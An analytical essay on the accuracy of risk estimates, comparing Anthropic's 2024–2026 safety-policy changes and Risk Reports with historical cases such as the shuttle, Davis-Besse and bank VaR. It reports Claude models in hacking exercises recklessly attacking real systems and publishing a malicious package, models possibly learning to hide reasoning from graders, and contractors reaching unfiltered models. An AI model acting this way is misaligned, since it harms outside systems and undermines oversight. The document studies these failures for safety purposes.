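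Anthropic's first policy included a numerical margin of that kind. It required the company's tests to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective computing power to reach a dangerous level. Anthropic removed this buffer in October 2024 because it could not confidently predict how large it needed to be. That uncertainty is a weak reason to have no margin, though Anthropic did replace the number with a requirement to show that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold and to make informal forecasts of further progress.

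The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with safety margins most directly. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, as a number, a band or a description. It must also define risk tiers based on capabilities and explain in advance how it will use these tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It may add risk estimates to the tiers. It then applies these criteria, "incorporating a safety margin", and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

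That margin has to allow for weaknesses in the assessment. The code's examples include the historical accuracy of similar assessments and tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. Past errors in risk estimates, like those at NASA and Davis-Besse, are therefore relevant to a decision under the code, at least if an AI assessment counts as similar. But the code lets the company choose the size of the margin. The invented developer's estimate was one-fifth of its tolerance, so it would pass with a margin factor of three and fail with a factor of ten. The code also has no general rule about which should prevail when a capability tier and a risk estimate point to different decisions. The company decides this when it writes its criteria, though the EU's AI Office can challenge the decision.

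### Rewriting the threshold

A developer can also loosen its safeguards by changing the threshold that triggers them. Anthropic did this in May 2026 with its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker, while the new one covers only models that can "functionally substitute" for rare experts.

| | Before May 2026 | Since May 2026 |
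|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significant help | Replaces one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| Attackers | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Work covered | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | The whole process, from designing the agent to deploying it |
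| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

In its public change log, Anthropic (2026) said it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". On this view, the main barrier to new weapons of this kind is a shortage of a few hundred exceptional scientists, so the dangerous AI model is one that can stand in for them. In the Opus 4.8 system card, the company described the change as a clarification of its original meaning.

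In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the new threshold "strictly harder" to cross and objected to presenting a weakening as a clarification. He doubts that the lack of a specialist is the only barrier that matters. A well-funded state might succeed with a group of second-rank virologists, and a model could be dangerous even if it could not help with every step. Several modest barriers together may protect the public, but a model that lowered each of them slightly would not meet the new definition.

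Mowshowitz's "strictly" goes slightly too far, because the new version covers weapons on the scale of COVID-19, while the old one required something far worse. But he is right about the amount of help. Anthropic defended the change by saying that its earlier arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold would also show that it had not crossed the new one. But that would be true whenever a company made a threshold harder to cross. To show that the change was only a clarification, Anthropic would need to argue that any model crossing the old threshold would also cross the new one.

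According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models may give relevant attackers "significant uplift", but found that they did not meet the new threshold. That phrase is very close to the wording Anthropic had removed three months earlier. The models may not have met the old threshold either, since it required weapons far worse than COVID-19.

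The rewrite probably changed the safeguards little. Under the current policy, crossing this threshold would require Anthropic to apply ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon. The policy only recommends the much more expensive part, security against theft by states. Anthropic was also open about the change. It recorded the change in the policy's changelog, showed the new wording beside the old in the system card, and covered it in a section of its *Risk Report* (2026).

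Anthropic had loosened its requirements before. In October 2024 it decided that an early level of autonomous ability, which had triggered stricter safeguards, would only prompt further testing. In May 2025, eight days before it first activated its ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard, which no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. It has also added thresholds, including one in March 2025 for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

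Rewriting a threshold can do more damage than using a risk estimate to relax safeguards, because it affects every later model. An analyst who asks for lighter safeguards has to defend an estimate for one system, while someone who redefines the threshold can cite a better understanding of the danger and need not give a number. NASA officials similarly argued that a cracked turbine blade should count as a failure only if it had broken completely. A one-way rule that restricts only risk estimates would still let people loosen requirements by redefining thresholds.

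In a later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points out that if developers can never loosen a rule, they cannot risk making it strict in the first place. Mowshowitz would allow loosening on good evidence but wants a much stricter standard than developers apply now, especially when a pending model prompts the change. Developers should sometimes honour a threshold and accept the drawbacks even after they have come to think it misguided. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The policy sets no standard of evidence for a change and no minimum interval between a change and the release of a model that benefits from it.

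### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

Anthropic abandoned its fixed safeguard levels partly because they discouraged honest judgments about whether a model had crossed a threshold. As Williams and Freund explain the argument, crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. Withholding that declaration would have misled the public about the danger. German banks reported lower default probabilities when those estimates determined their capital requirements. Developers face a similar temptation if a threshold judgment determines whether they can release a product.

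Deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold can take a lot of judgment, which leaves room for bias. Under its old policy, Anthropic had to produce a detailed argument about misalignment once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so that the public did not have to rely on the verdict alone. Two weeks later, its new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

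Developers sometimes apply stricter safeguards before they have established that a model requires them. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, because it could no longer rule this out. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability, also without definitive evidence. In both cases the safeguards were ready and the company could still sell the product. Developers probably have a much stronger incentive to avoid concluding that a model has crossed a threshold when the required safeguard doesn't yet exist, as with security that could withstand the most capable states.

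If the argument is right, developers should declare thresholds crossed more readily once less depends on the declaration, and one case now fits. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met on 10 November 2026, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, Anthropic had published a system card that judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling of progress that the company either observes or expects.

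This is weak evidence, however. Anthropic's models had become more capable in the meantime, which might have led to the same declaration under the old rules. The company also made the declaration in a filing for its share offering, where omitting an important risk can lead to lawsuits, so it had a reason for candour unrelated to its safety policy. The filing also gave few details of the forecasts behind the declaration. Zinner notes that it did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

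Williams and Freund worry that if Anthropic admits publicly to unacceptable risk under the new policy and then releases the model anyway, the public won't react as it would have to a pause. They still prefer the new policy, partly because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. If Anthropic had kept both the commitment to pause and the exception for competitors, they argue, it would have had a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

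A one-way rule would leave this incentive in place. If a low estimate could never lighten the safeguards, a developer that wanted to avoid them would have more reason to dispute the threshold verdict or rewrite the threshold. An outside body could make those decisions instead. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which companies must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate. Its current policy requires an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. The reviewers can criticise the company's decision but cannot overrule it.

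## How the first published AI risk assessments have fared

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second on 14 August. In February, when its most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic graded four dangers in words, rating three of them "very low". All three of those grades had changed by the August report. The August grades below come from Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* and from Mowshowitz.

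| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by misaligned AI inside powerful organisations | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research that advances technology dangerously fast | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible, for weapons of both types |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | As above |

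### Eleven months without filters

The February grade for known weapons relied heavily on the classifiers that filter out dangerous exchanges. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside contractors talk with Claude models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the conversations never reached the people who review suspicious traffic.

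In February, Anthropic listed manual vetting of anyone exempt from the filters as one of its protections. But outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic wrote in August that its first report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it now says the risk in February was low instead of very low. The correction must concern known weapons, because Anthropic had already graded the risk from novel ones as "low".

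Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had typed, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same platforms, and 378 of the other 440 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous answers so that the company can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short.

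This is good evidence against widespread misuse, but a single careful attacker could have escaped notice. Suppose the 30 transcripts were drawn at random from the 378 flagged ones, and ten of the 378 concealed a real attempt to build a weapon. The sample would have missed all ten 43% of the time. An attacker would also have been hardest to spot in red-teaming, where asking dangerous questions was the job. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got such a job at one of its vendors before April 2026.

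The filters were missing on one route where Anthropic believed they were in place. The risk assessors believed this too, so their estimate failed along with the safeguard, as had happened at Davis-Besse. Nobody had used a risk estimate to argue for turning the filters off.

Anthropic concluded from the discovery that there are more likely to be "other, similar issues unknown to us". That reasoning is sound. If a company with 20 routes to its models checks five and finds the filters off on one, a reasonable guess is that they are also off on about three of the other 15.

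Other failures that Anthropic disclosed in August support the same conclusion. In April, a few contractors exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which was available without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic had also tried to keep models' written reasoning out of the grading process during training, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to hide it. The company repeatedly believed it had almost solved the problem, then found more leaks. For Mythos Preview, the leaks affected an estimated 5.1% of training episodes. Filters meant to keep transcripts of deceptive AI behaviour out of the training data were misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed.

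The public knows about these errors because Anthropic looked for them and published what it found. The Next Web notes that no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A developer with a clean public record may have had fewer failures or looked less hard for them.

### Why the misalignment grade rose

The misalignment grade was already "very low" before the first Risk Report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the company's models very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Mythos Preview, kept the grade but said the risk was higher than for earlier models. In August the grade rose to "low".

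Anthropic raised this grade for a different reason from the weapons correction. It had become less certain, but it did not claim to have found that the risk was higher. A margin factor does roughly the same thing to a numerical estimate. Anthropic cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Senior people at the company disagreed about the change, according to Claude Mythos 5's review of the draft, which Anthropic commissioned and published.

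Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could not consistently rate the overall misalignment risk as "very low". It rated one part of that risk, the danger that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned, as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

The incidents that prompted the change happened during hacking exercises. Testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected, and they attacked real systems. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

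The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model whose sabotage risk Anthropic rated "very low" the following month. The missed incident is a reason for some caution about the review of contractor traffic, which also relied on an AI search.

Anthropic at first described the three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It changed its mind after publishing the August report, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly (Anthropic, 2026). It also said that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

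None of this shows that "very low" was wrong in February. The grade concerned sabotage that would make a global catastrophe much more likely, whereas these models stuck to the exercises they had been given and did not try to hide what they did. But one of Anthropic's main arguments for the grade was that its audits would probably have revealed dangerous misalignment, and that argument is weaker now that the audits have missed a less dangerous kind.

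### METR's review of the automated-research grade

METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the February grade for automated research. It had already reviewed a separate Anthropic report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but said that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion and that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone.

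Opus 4.6 had scored so highly on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability that the tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1 in 10,000. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%.

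Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure but noted that people may be less willing to defend an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey. Even without pressure, following up only on the high answers biases the result. If some employees misread the question and answered too high while others answered too low, only the first group can correct the mistake.

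METR also objected to how Anthropic inferred the risk from the survey. It argued that Anthropic had shown, at best, that full automation was not close, but AI could speed up progress enormously without full automation if humans kept choosing the direction of research and AI did everything else.

METR accepted the grade largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had measured the model's abilities itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. The conclusion therefore held up better than the method. That is little comfort for the next model, because a developer has to grade it before months of public use have supplied the missing evidence. (Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, which METR wants to drop from future agreements. It did not use the veto or redact anything.)

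By August the tests had become even less informative, and Anthropic said it was less confident than before because the most concrete ones no longer detected improvements. In November it declared that the automated-research threshold had been met. The February grade may have been right about Opus 4.6, but it was useful for only a few months.

### Why nobody can score "very low"

The usual way to score a forecast is to compare its probability with what happened. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave a 10% chance to something that did not happen scores 0.01, and one who gave it 90% scores 0.81. A risk estimate of "very low" can't be scored this way because it doesn't include a number to compare with the outcome.

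Anthropic's policy page describes Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but Mowshowitz notes that the company has not strictly defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium". Suppose developers publish 20 reports, each of which grades the chance of some catastrophe in the coming year as "very low". If that means 1 in 100, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the catastrophes will happen. If it means 1 in a million, the chance is 1 in 50,000. A single catastrophe would all but refute the grades if "very low" meant 1 in a million, but the developers could say afterwards that they had meant 1 in 100 and were unlucky.

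For the same reason, nobody can say how large February's error was. The change from "very low" to "low" might be a factor of two or a thousand. The NRC could measure its error at Davis-Besse because both estimates were numbers. Nobody can apply a tenfold margin to a word either, although a rule could require developers to treat every grade as one step higher.

Risk grades expressed in words can still be useful. Readers can compare a company's grades over time, check the reasons behind them, and notice, as Mowshowitz did, when parts of an assessment contradict its overall grade. The contractor gap discredited the February grade even though no attack had occurred, because it disproved an assumption the grade depended on.

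### Models that do give numbers

In August, Anthropic published probabilities for a catastrophe involving novel weapons far worse than COVID-19. As Mowshowitz reports, each well-resourced group has a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop such a weapon, each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. Anthropic's total ranges from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Multiplying the three probabilities gives these totals if there are ten such groups.

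The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per year, like the one in the invented bioweapons case, the high estimate is 20 times the tolerance and the low estimate is one-twentieth of it, so the choice of estimate would decide whether the risk is within the tolerance. Mowshowitz thinks even the high estimate is too low, partly because pathogens have escaped by accident before. He also objects that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. None of the three steps states AI's contribution separately, so a reader can't use them to work out how much risk Claude adds.

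Later reports of misuse provide some evidence about the number of attempts, which is especially hard to estimate. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a review of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists whose work with Claude could have supported weapons development, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counted five cases. The number of attempts could be lower, because research that could support a weapon often has an innocent purpose, or higher, because the count omits anyone Anthropic failed to detect.

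Cyberattacks are far more common than biological ones, which makes them a better subject for a testable model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different attacks. Each divides an attack into steps and represents how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts and language models used as simulated experts estimated these quantities from an AI system's scores on hacking tests. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of total harm.

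Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these results with later attacks. This would be possible but difficult. Insurers and police can count attacks and losses, at least roughly, but the models estimate how much harm AI adds. Testing those estimates would require knowing how many attacks would have happened without AI.

### A forecast that events did test

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity to estimate the annual chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to 0.4% if there were also safeguards that included mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and better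 protection of AI models against misuse.

Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. Tests that the institute ran with the biosecurity group SecureBio suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. If so, most of the experts were wrong by at least five years about a development in their own field.

An error about timing can make a risk estimate too low even if every other judgement in it is right. Suppose an analyst in early 2025 had accepted the experts' risk estimates, 1.5% if AI matched the virologists and 0.3% if it didn't, but thought there was only a 5% chance of a match that year. The analyst's overall estimate would have been 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.3%, or 0.36%. Once AI had the ability, the estimate would have been 1.5%, about four times as high.

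The experts' estimates of harm remain untested, because the early arrival tested only a forecast of capability. The experts may have overestimated how much a model that does well on a written test would help someone in a laboratory, in which case the true risk rose by less than they said. Waiting will not settle this soon, because it would take almost 250 consecutive years without such an epidemic to favour an annual risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by 20 to 1.

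## What the cases share and where they differ

The AI assessments are too recent and too vaguely worded to score, so most of the evidence on how far off risk estimates can be comes from the older cases. The ratio in the table is the observed rate, or a later estimate of it, divided by the original estimate. A ratio above 1 means the original estimate was too low.

| Case | Kind of estimate | Estimate | Outcome | Ratio | Who gained from a low estimate | Operating data | Loosened a requirement? |
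|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, NASA management | Assertion | 1 in 100,000 per flight | 2 losses in 135 flights | 1,500 | NASA | Nearly 2,900 flights of other rockets | No |
| Shuttle, 1995 | PRA | 1 in 131 per flight | As above | 2 | NASA | Over a decade of flights | No |
| Apollo landings | Reliability calculation | Over 95% chance of failure | 1 failure in 7 attempts | 0.15 | Nobody | Very little | No |
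| Reactor Safety Study | PRA | 1 in 20,000 per year | 3 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years | 4 | Nuclear industry | 200 reactor-years | No |
| Fukushima | PRA of internal failures | 1 in a million per year | 3 cores melted | 140, from near misses in the region | TEPCO | Decades, without a great tsunami | No |
| Davis-Besse | PRA | 5 in 100,000 per year | 6 in 1,000, on later analysis | 110 | FirstEnergy | Cracks at six sister plants | Yes |
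| UBS trading losses | Statistical model | 1% of days | 16 days in one quarter | 25 | UBS | Years of mostly calm days | Yes |
| AAA mortgage CDOs | Statistical model, partly overridden | Below 0.01% | 50% defaulted | Over 5,000 | Banks, rating agencies | Little on linked defaults | Yes |
| German company loans | Banks' own models | 1.8% per year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.2 to 1.7 | Banks | Years of defaults | Yes |
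| Twin-engine flights | Past frequency | 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | 0.01 or lower | 0.5 or less | Airlines | 250,000 engine-hours | Yes |
| 787 battery | Past frequency, other equipment | 1 in 10 million hours | 2 in 52,000 hours | 400 | Boeing | None in airliners | No |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Words | "Very low" | Raised to "low" | Unknown | Anthropic | Months | No |

Few of the famous failures involved using an estimate to loosen a requirement, which is the test in the table's last column. NASA's managers, TEPCO and Boeing all badly underestimated a risk, but none of them used the estimate that way. Five estimates in the table did loosen a requirement, and three of those come from banking. The other two are Davis-Besse, where the delay prolonged a serious danger by seven weeks, and the twin-engine flights, where the relaxation has held for decades. The table omits the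 NRC's many other relaxations because nobody has measured how they turned out.

In nearly every case, the people who gained from a low estimate also made it or supplied its inputs. This was true of the airlines as well as the banks, so a motive alone doesn't predict a large error. The quality of the data is a better predictor. The airlines and the German banks had long records of what they were estimating, and their ratios are close to 1. Boeing's data came from other equipment, and the rating agencies had almost no data on defaults that happen together. NASA's managers are an exception, because they had plenty of data and ignored it.

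### How much risk the analysts missed

Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure how much risk is missing from assessments of new systems. They divided the total risk by the part that a detailed PRA would have shown at the time. The rest of the risk comes from dangers that nobody had thought of or that people knew about but underrated.

| System | Total risk divided by known risk | Source of the factor |
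|---|---|---|
| Delta rocket | 1 | Failure record |
| Atlas rocket | 3 | Failure record |
| Shuttle before its 25th flight | 5 | Late PRA with the lessons of both accidents removed |
| Early nuclear power | 4 to 10 | Accidents compared with the Reactor Safety Study |
| Molniya/Soyuz rockets | 10 | Failure record |

For the shuttle, they started from the retrospective study that put the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12. One of them then replaced its values for debris strikes during ascent and catastrophic booster failure with the much lower ones that analysts gave these dangers late in the programme. The change was meant to show what a good PRA would have found if neither accident had happened. It lowers the first flight's risk to 1 in 42, a factor of 3.5. The same change lowers the risk by a factor of about 5 just before the Challenger accident and about 3 before the 87th flight.

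The rocket factors have a different basis, because nobody had done a PRA for most of these rockets. Atlas had its first ten failures in 19 flights, an early failure rate of 53%. For Molniya/Soyuz, Benjamin and colleagues fitted one curve to the steep early fall in the failure rate and another to the slow decline that followed, and treated the second as the known risk. Extended back to the first flight, the curves start at 72% and 7.3%, which gives the factor of 10. This "known" risk is what remained after engineers had fixed the early faults, and no analyst had estimated it in advance. The factor therefore measures how unreliable a new rocket is, which is not quite the same as how wrong a risk estimate would have been.

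How far the nuclear accident rate exceeded the Reactor Safety Study's estimate depends on the period counted. The rate was 4 times the estimate over the period that includes all three accidents, and 10 times over the first 4,000 reactor-years, which include only Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Because the higher factor is based on only two accidents, its 90% confidence range runs from about 2 to about 30. Benjamin and colleagues also chose the shorter period knowing that it included both accidents, and Chernobyl's reactor was not a type that the Reactor Safety Study had covered.

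Benjamin and colleagues attribute the differences between the launch systems to how they were developed. Soviet engineers developed Molniya/Soyuz in extreme haste, and American engineers developed Atlas under moderately strong time pressure. Delta was an improved version of Thor, which had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, and Delta's designers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Benjamin and colleagues also expect a larger factor where cost and schedule come before safety, where management is hierarchical and where the technology is new. These explanations are plausible, but four launch systems are too few to show which condition matters most.

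According to the same study, a launch system's total risk typically halves after about 40 flights, because engineers fix each fault once it appears. After 125 flights with a steady record, Benjamin and colleagues would add no margin for hidden risk. The shuttle is an awkward example, since NASA lost Columbia on the program's 113th flight. In a later paper, Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk sometimes rose, for instance when NASA gave up safety margin for performance. The halving also depends on keeping the same design in service. AI developers replace their models within months, and it is unclear whether each new model resembles Delta, which drew on lessons from Thor, or a rocket designed from scratch.

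Hindsight can distort the shuttle factor in both directions. The calculation adds back only the dangers that later accidents exposed. It leaves out any danger that never caused an accident, which makes the factor too low. If both shuttles had landed safely, the same method would have found no hidden risk, although the shuttle would have been just as dangerous. The late PRA may also give the two known causes too much weight, which would make the factor too high.

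Benjamin and colleagues warn that their factors don't apply to a PRA that knowingly leaves out important dangers. TEPCO's PRA is therefore outside their scope, and so is the shuttle PRA that gave 1 in 131, which covered only some of the orbiter's systems. (The fuller 2015 version of their study dates that PRA to 1995, which confirms that the 1985 in their earlier chart was a misprint.)

### How often new rockets fail

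Launch records provide a larger sample of new systems than any other field here, and they show how much the failure rate depends on what counts as new. Benjamin and colleagues found that 28% of launches failed across the first five launches of each of 15 systems worldwide, compared with about 7% of all launches. Cross and Vesely counted 15 failures in 151 first and second flights of American rockets since 1980, or about 1 in 10. Seradata's *Maiden flights are becoming more reliable* puts the loss rate for the first flights of brand-new rockets since 1990 at 50%, though only three of the ten since 2000 failed.

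The American figure is lowest partly because Cross and Vesely included only developers that already had at least five successful launches. They also counted an existing rocket as new if it had a new engine or upper stage. Experience and proven parts therefore seem to remove much of the early risk, as they did for Delta.

Cross and Vesely then calculated the risk for a hypothetical rocket from the early failure rates of its engines, separation systems and other parts. The risk was 13.4%, or about 1 in 7. It fell to 9% when they gave credit for parts that had already flown on other rockets.

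Cross and Vesely's estimate drops from 1 in 7 to 1 in 14 after one flight and to 1 in 75 after ten, much faster than the halving in 40 flights that Benjamin and colleagues found. This is mainly because Cross and Vesely assume all of those flights succeed, whereas the older rockets kept failing while their engineers learned. A clean record is good evidence when the starting risk is 1 in 7, because ten successes in a row would then be fairly unlikely (about 21%). Ten clean flights would barely change an estimate that started at 1 in 10,000.

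In 2000 the FAA proposed ignoring such differences. It would have assumed a 31% chance of failure for each of a launch vehicle's first 15 flights and 10% for each of the next 15, and relied on the vehicle's own record only after that. The agency later called this method rigid.

### Causes that recur

Omission errors account for most of the largest ratios, but someone already knew about most of the omitted dangers. TEPCO's engineers had estimated the chance of a large tsunami. An NRC memo had described how a leaking nozzle could corrode a reactor's lid. A development battery for the 787 had started a fire at a supplier's building. NASA had seen hot gas erode its O-rings, and Benjamin and colleagues class the dangers behind both shuttle accidents as underrated rather than unknown. In these cases analysts needed a thorough search of their own organisation's records, and an obligation to include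 what they found, more than they needed imagination.

Several of the estimates with omissions also misjudged how failures were linked, whether among Boeing's battery cells, TEPCO's neighbouring reactors or the mortgages in the rating agencies' models. The FAA's formula for the probability of losing both engines had the same weakness, but separate requirements addressed shared causes of failure.

The banks in particular relied on records that were too short. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, report that five large American banks based their VaR on one to five years of market data, about three on average. In 2007 such a record contained hardly any days like those that followed. More data from equally calm years would not have helped, just as Boeing would not have learned much about battery cells in an aircraft from a larger sample of industrial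 cells.

The effect of pressure from people who benefit from low estimates is harder to isolate. Only the German loan study measured it directly, and there it lowered estimates by 22% to 29%, far less than the hundredfold errors caused by omissions. But the German banks were estimating something that happens every year, and supervisors could check their estimates against the record. Estimators whose work can't be checked this way have far more freedom to underestimate the risk.

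*Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) describes exercises in which several teams received the same data about an industrial plant and estimated the chance that a gas release would kill civilians. The teams could choose their own methods. Their estimates commonly differed by a factor of more than a thousand, and in some cases by a factor of a million. When estimates vary this much, a company could get a convenient answer by choosing which analysts to hire, without anyone being dishonest.

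### The estimates nobody investigates

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong. Nobody checks the old estimate for a plant that closes after forty uneventful years, so large overestimates are almost impossible to detect. Suppose analysts put a plant's accident risk at 1 in 100,000 per year and the true risk is 1 in 10 million. The plant will almost certainly run for forty years without an accident, as it would if the estimate were right. An underestimate by the same factor is easier to detect. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 per year, about four in a hundred such plants would have an accident within forty years.

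Rae and colleagues searched for studies that tested whether risk assessments are accurate and found very few. They traced one published claim, that fault trees often underestimate risk "by many orders of magnitude", to a remark about a hypothetical case. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers also conclude, in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, that academics have done little research on the validity of these methods relative to how widely companies and regulators use them.

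The best systematic comparison comes from the chemical, oil and gas industries. Taylor (2016), in *Can Process Plant QRA Reduce Risk?*, followed up 92 quantitative risk analyses over 36 years, whether or not the plants had accidents. The plants had 26 major accidents in 7,134 unit-years (a unit is one section of a plant), and 16 of these killed a total of 138 people. Taylor calculates that accidents were about ten times as frequent as predicted. But the printed rate of 5.3 accidents per 1,000 unit-years doesn't match the counts, which give a rate of 3.6 and a ratio of about seven.

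Taylor attributes most of this error to managers. The analysts had foreseen most of the accidents and recommended ways to prevent them, but companies often acted too late or not at all. One gas platform rejected a formal system of work permits because it had no room for a permit office. Six years later an explosion during maintenance destroyed the platform and killed 11 people. If we exclude accidents that followed recommendations companies did not act on in time, the rate falls to 7 in 10,000, less than twice the prediction.

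This adjustment is fair to the analysts but less useful to someone deciding whether to relax a requirement. That person needs to know the risk of the plant as people run it, and an analysis that assumes its recommendations will be followed gives the risk of a better plant. The ratio of seven to ten is therefore the relevant one for that decision. Anthropic's February grade had a similar flaw to those analyses, because it assumed filters were running on a route where they were not. Taylor also judged which accidents the analyses had predicted, and an outsider might have been less generous.

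Banks' VaR estimates show that an estimate can be nearly right on average and still fail when the capital is needed. Before June 2007, the five American banks' VaR was roughly twice as high as their actual results justified, partly because the banks compared it with trading income that included fees. During the crisis it was far too low. Over the whole period, O'Brien and Szerszeń found that losses at four of the five banks exceeded VaR about as often as they should have, but almost all of those days fell in the crisis. UBS's experience was not unusual, since McKinsey reports that many banks had more than 30 such days in 2007 and 2008, when three to five would have been normal. O'Brien and Szerszeń's later study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (2017), also covered the years after the crisis and found that VaR had become too high again.

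Clear overestimates of rare disasters are harder to find. Apollo is the best example. Earthquake models may also be somewhat too high, but by less than it first appeared. Those for California, Japan, Italy, Nepal and France all predicted stronger shaking than historical records show. *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* (Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the difference to the equations that convert old descriptions of shaking into modern measurements.

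The NRC's first near-miss study is also a doubtful example, because it described the reactors as they were before the changes that followed Three Mile Island. At its core damage frequency of 2.3 in 1,000, American reactors would have had about six core damage accidents since 1998 instead of none, but Sattison (2004) reports in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that the estimate for 1980 and 1981 was already down to 1.6 in 10,000. Some of that fall may also reflect the crude models of the time, which did not distinguish much between plants.

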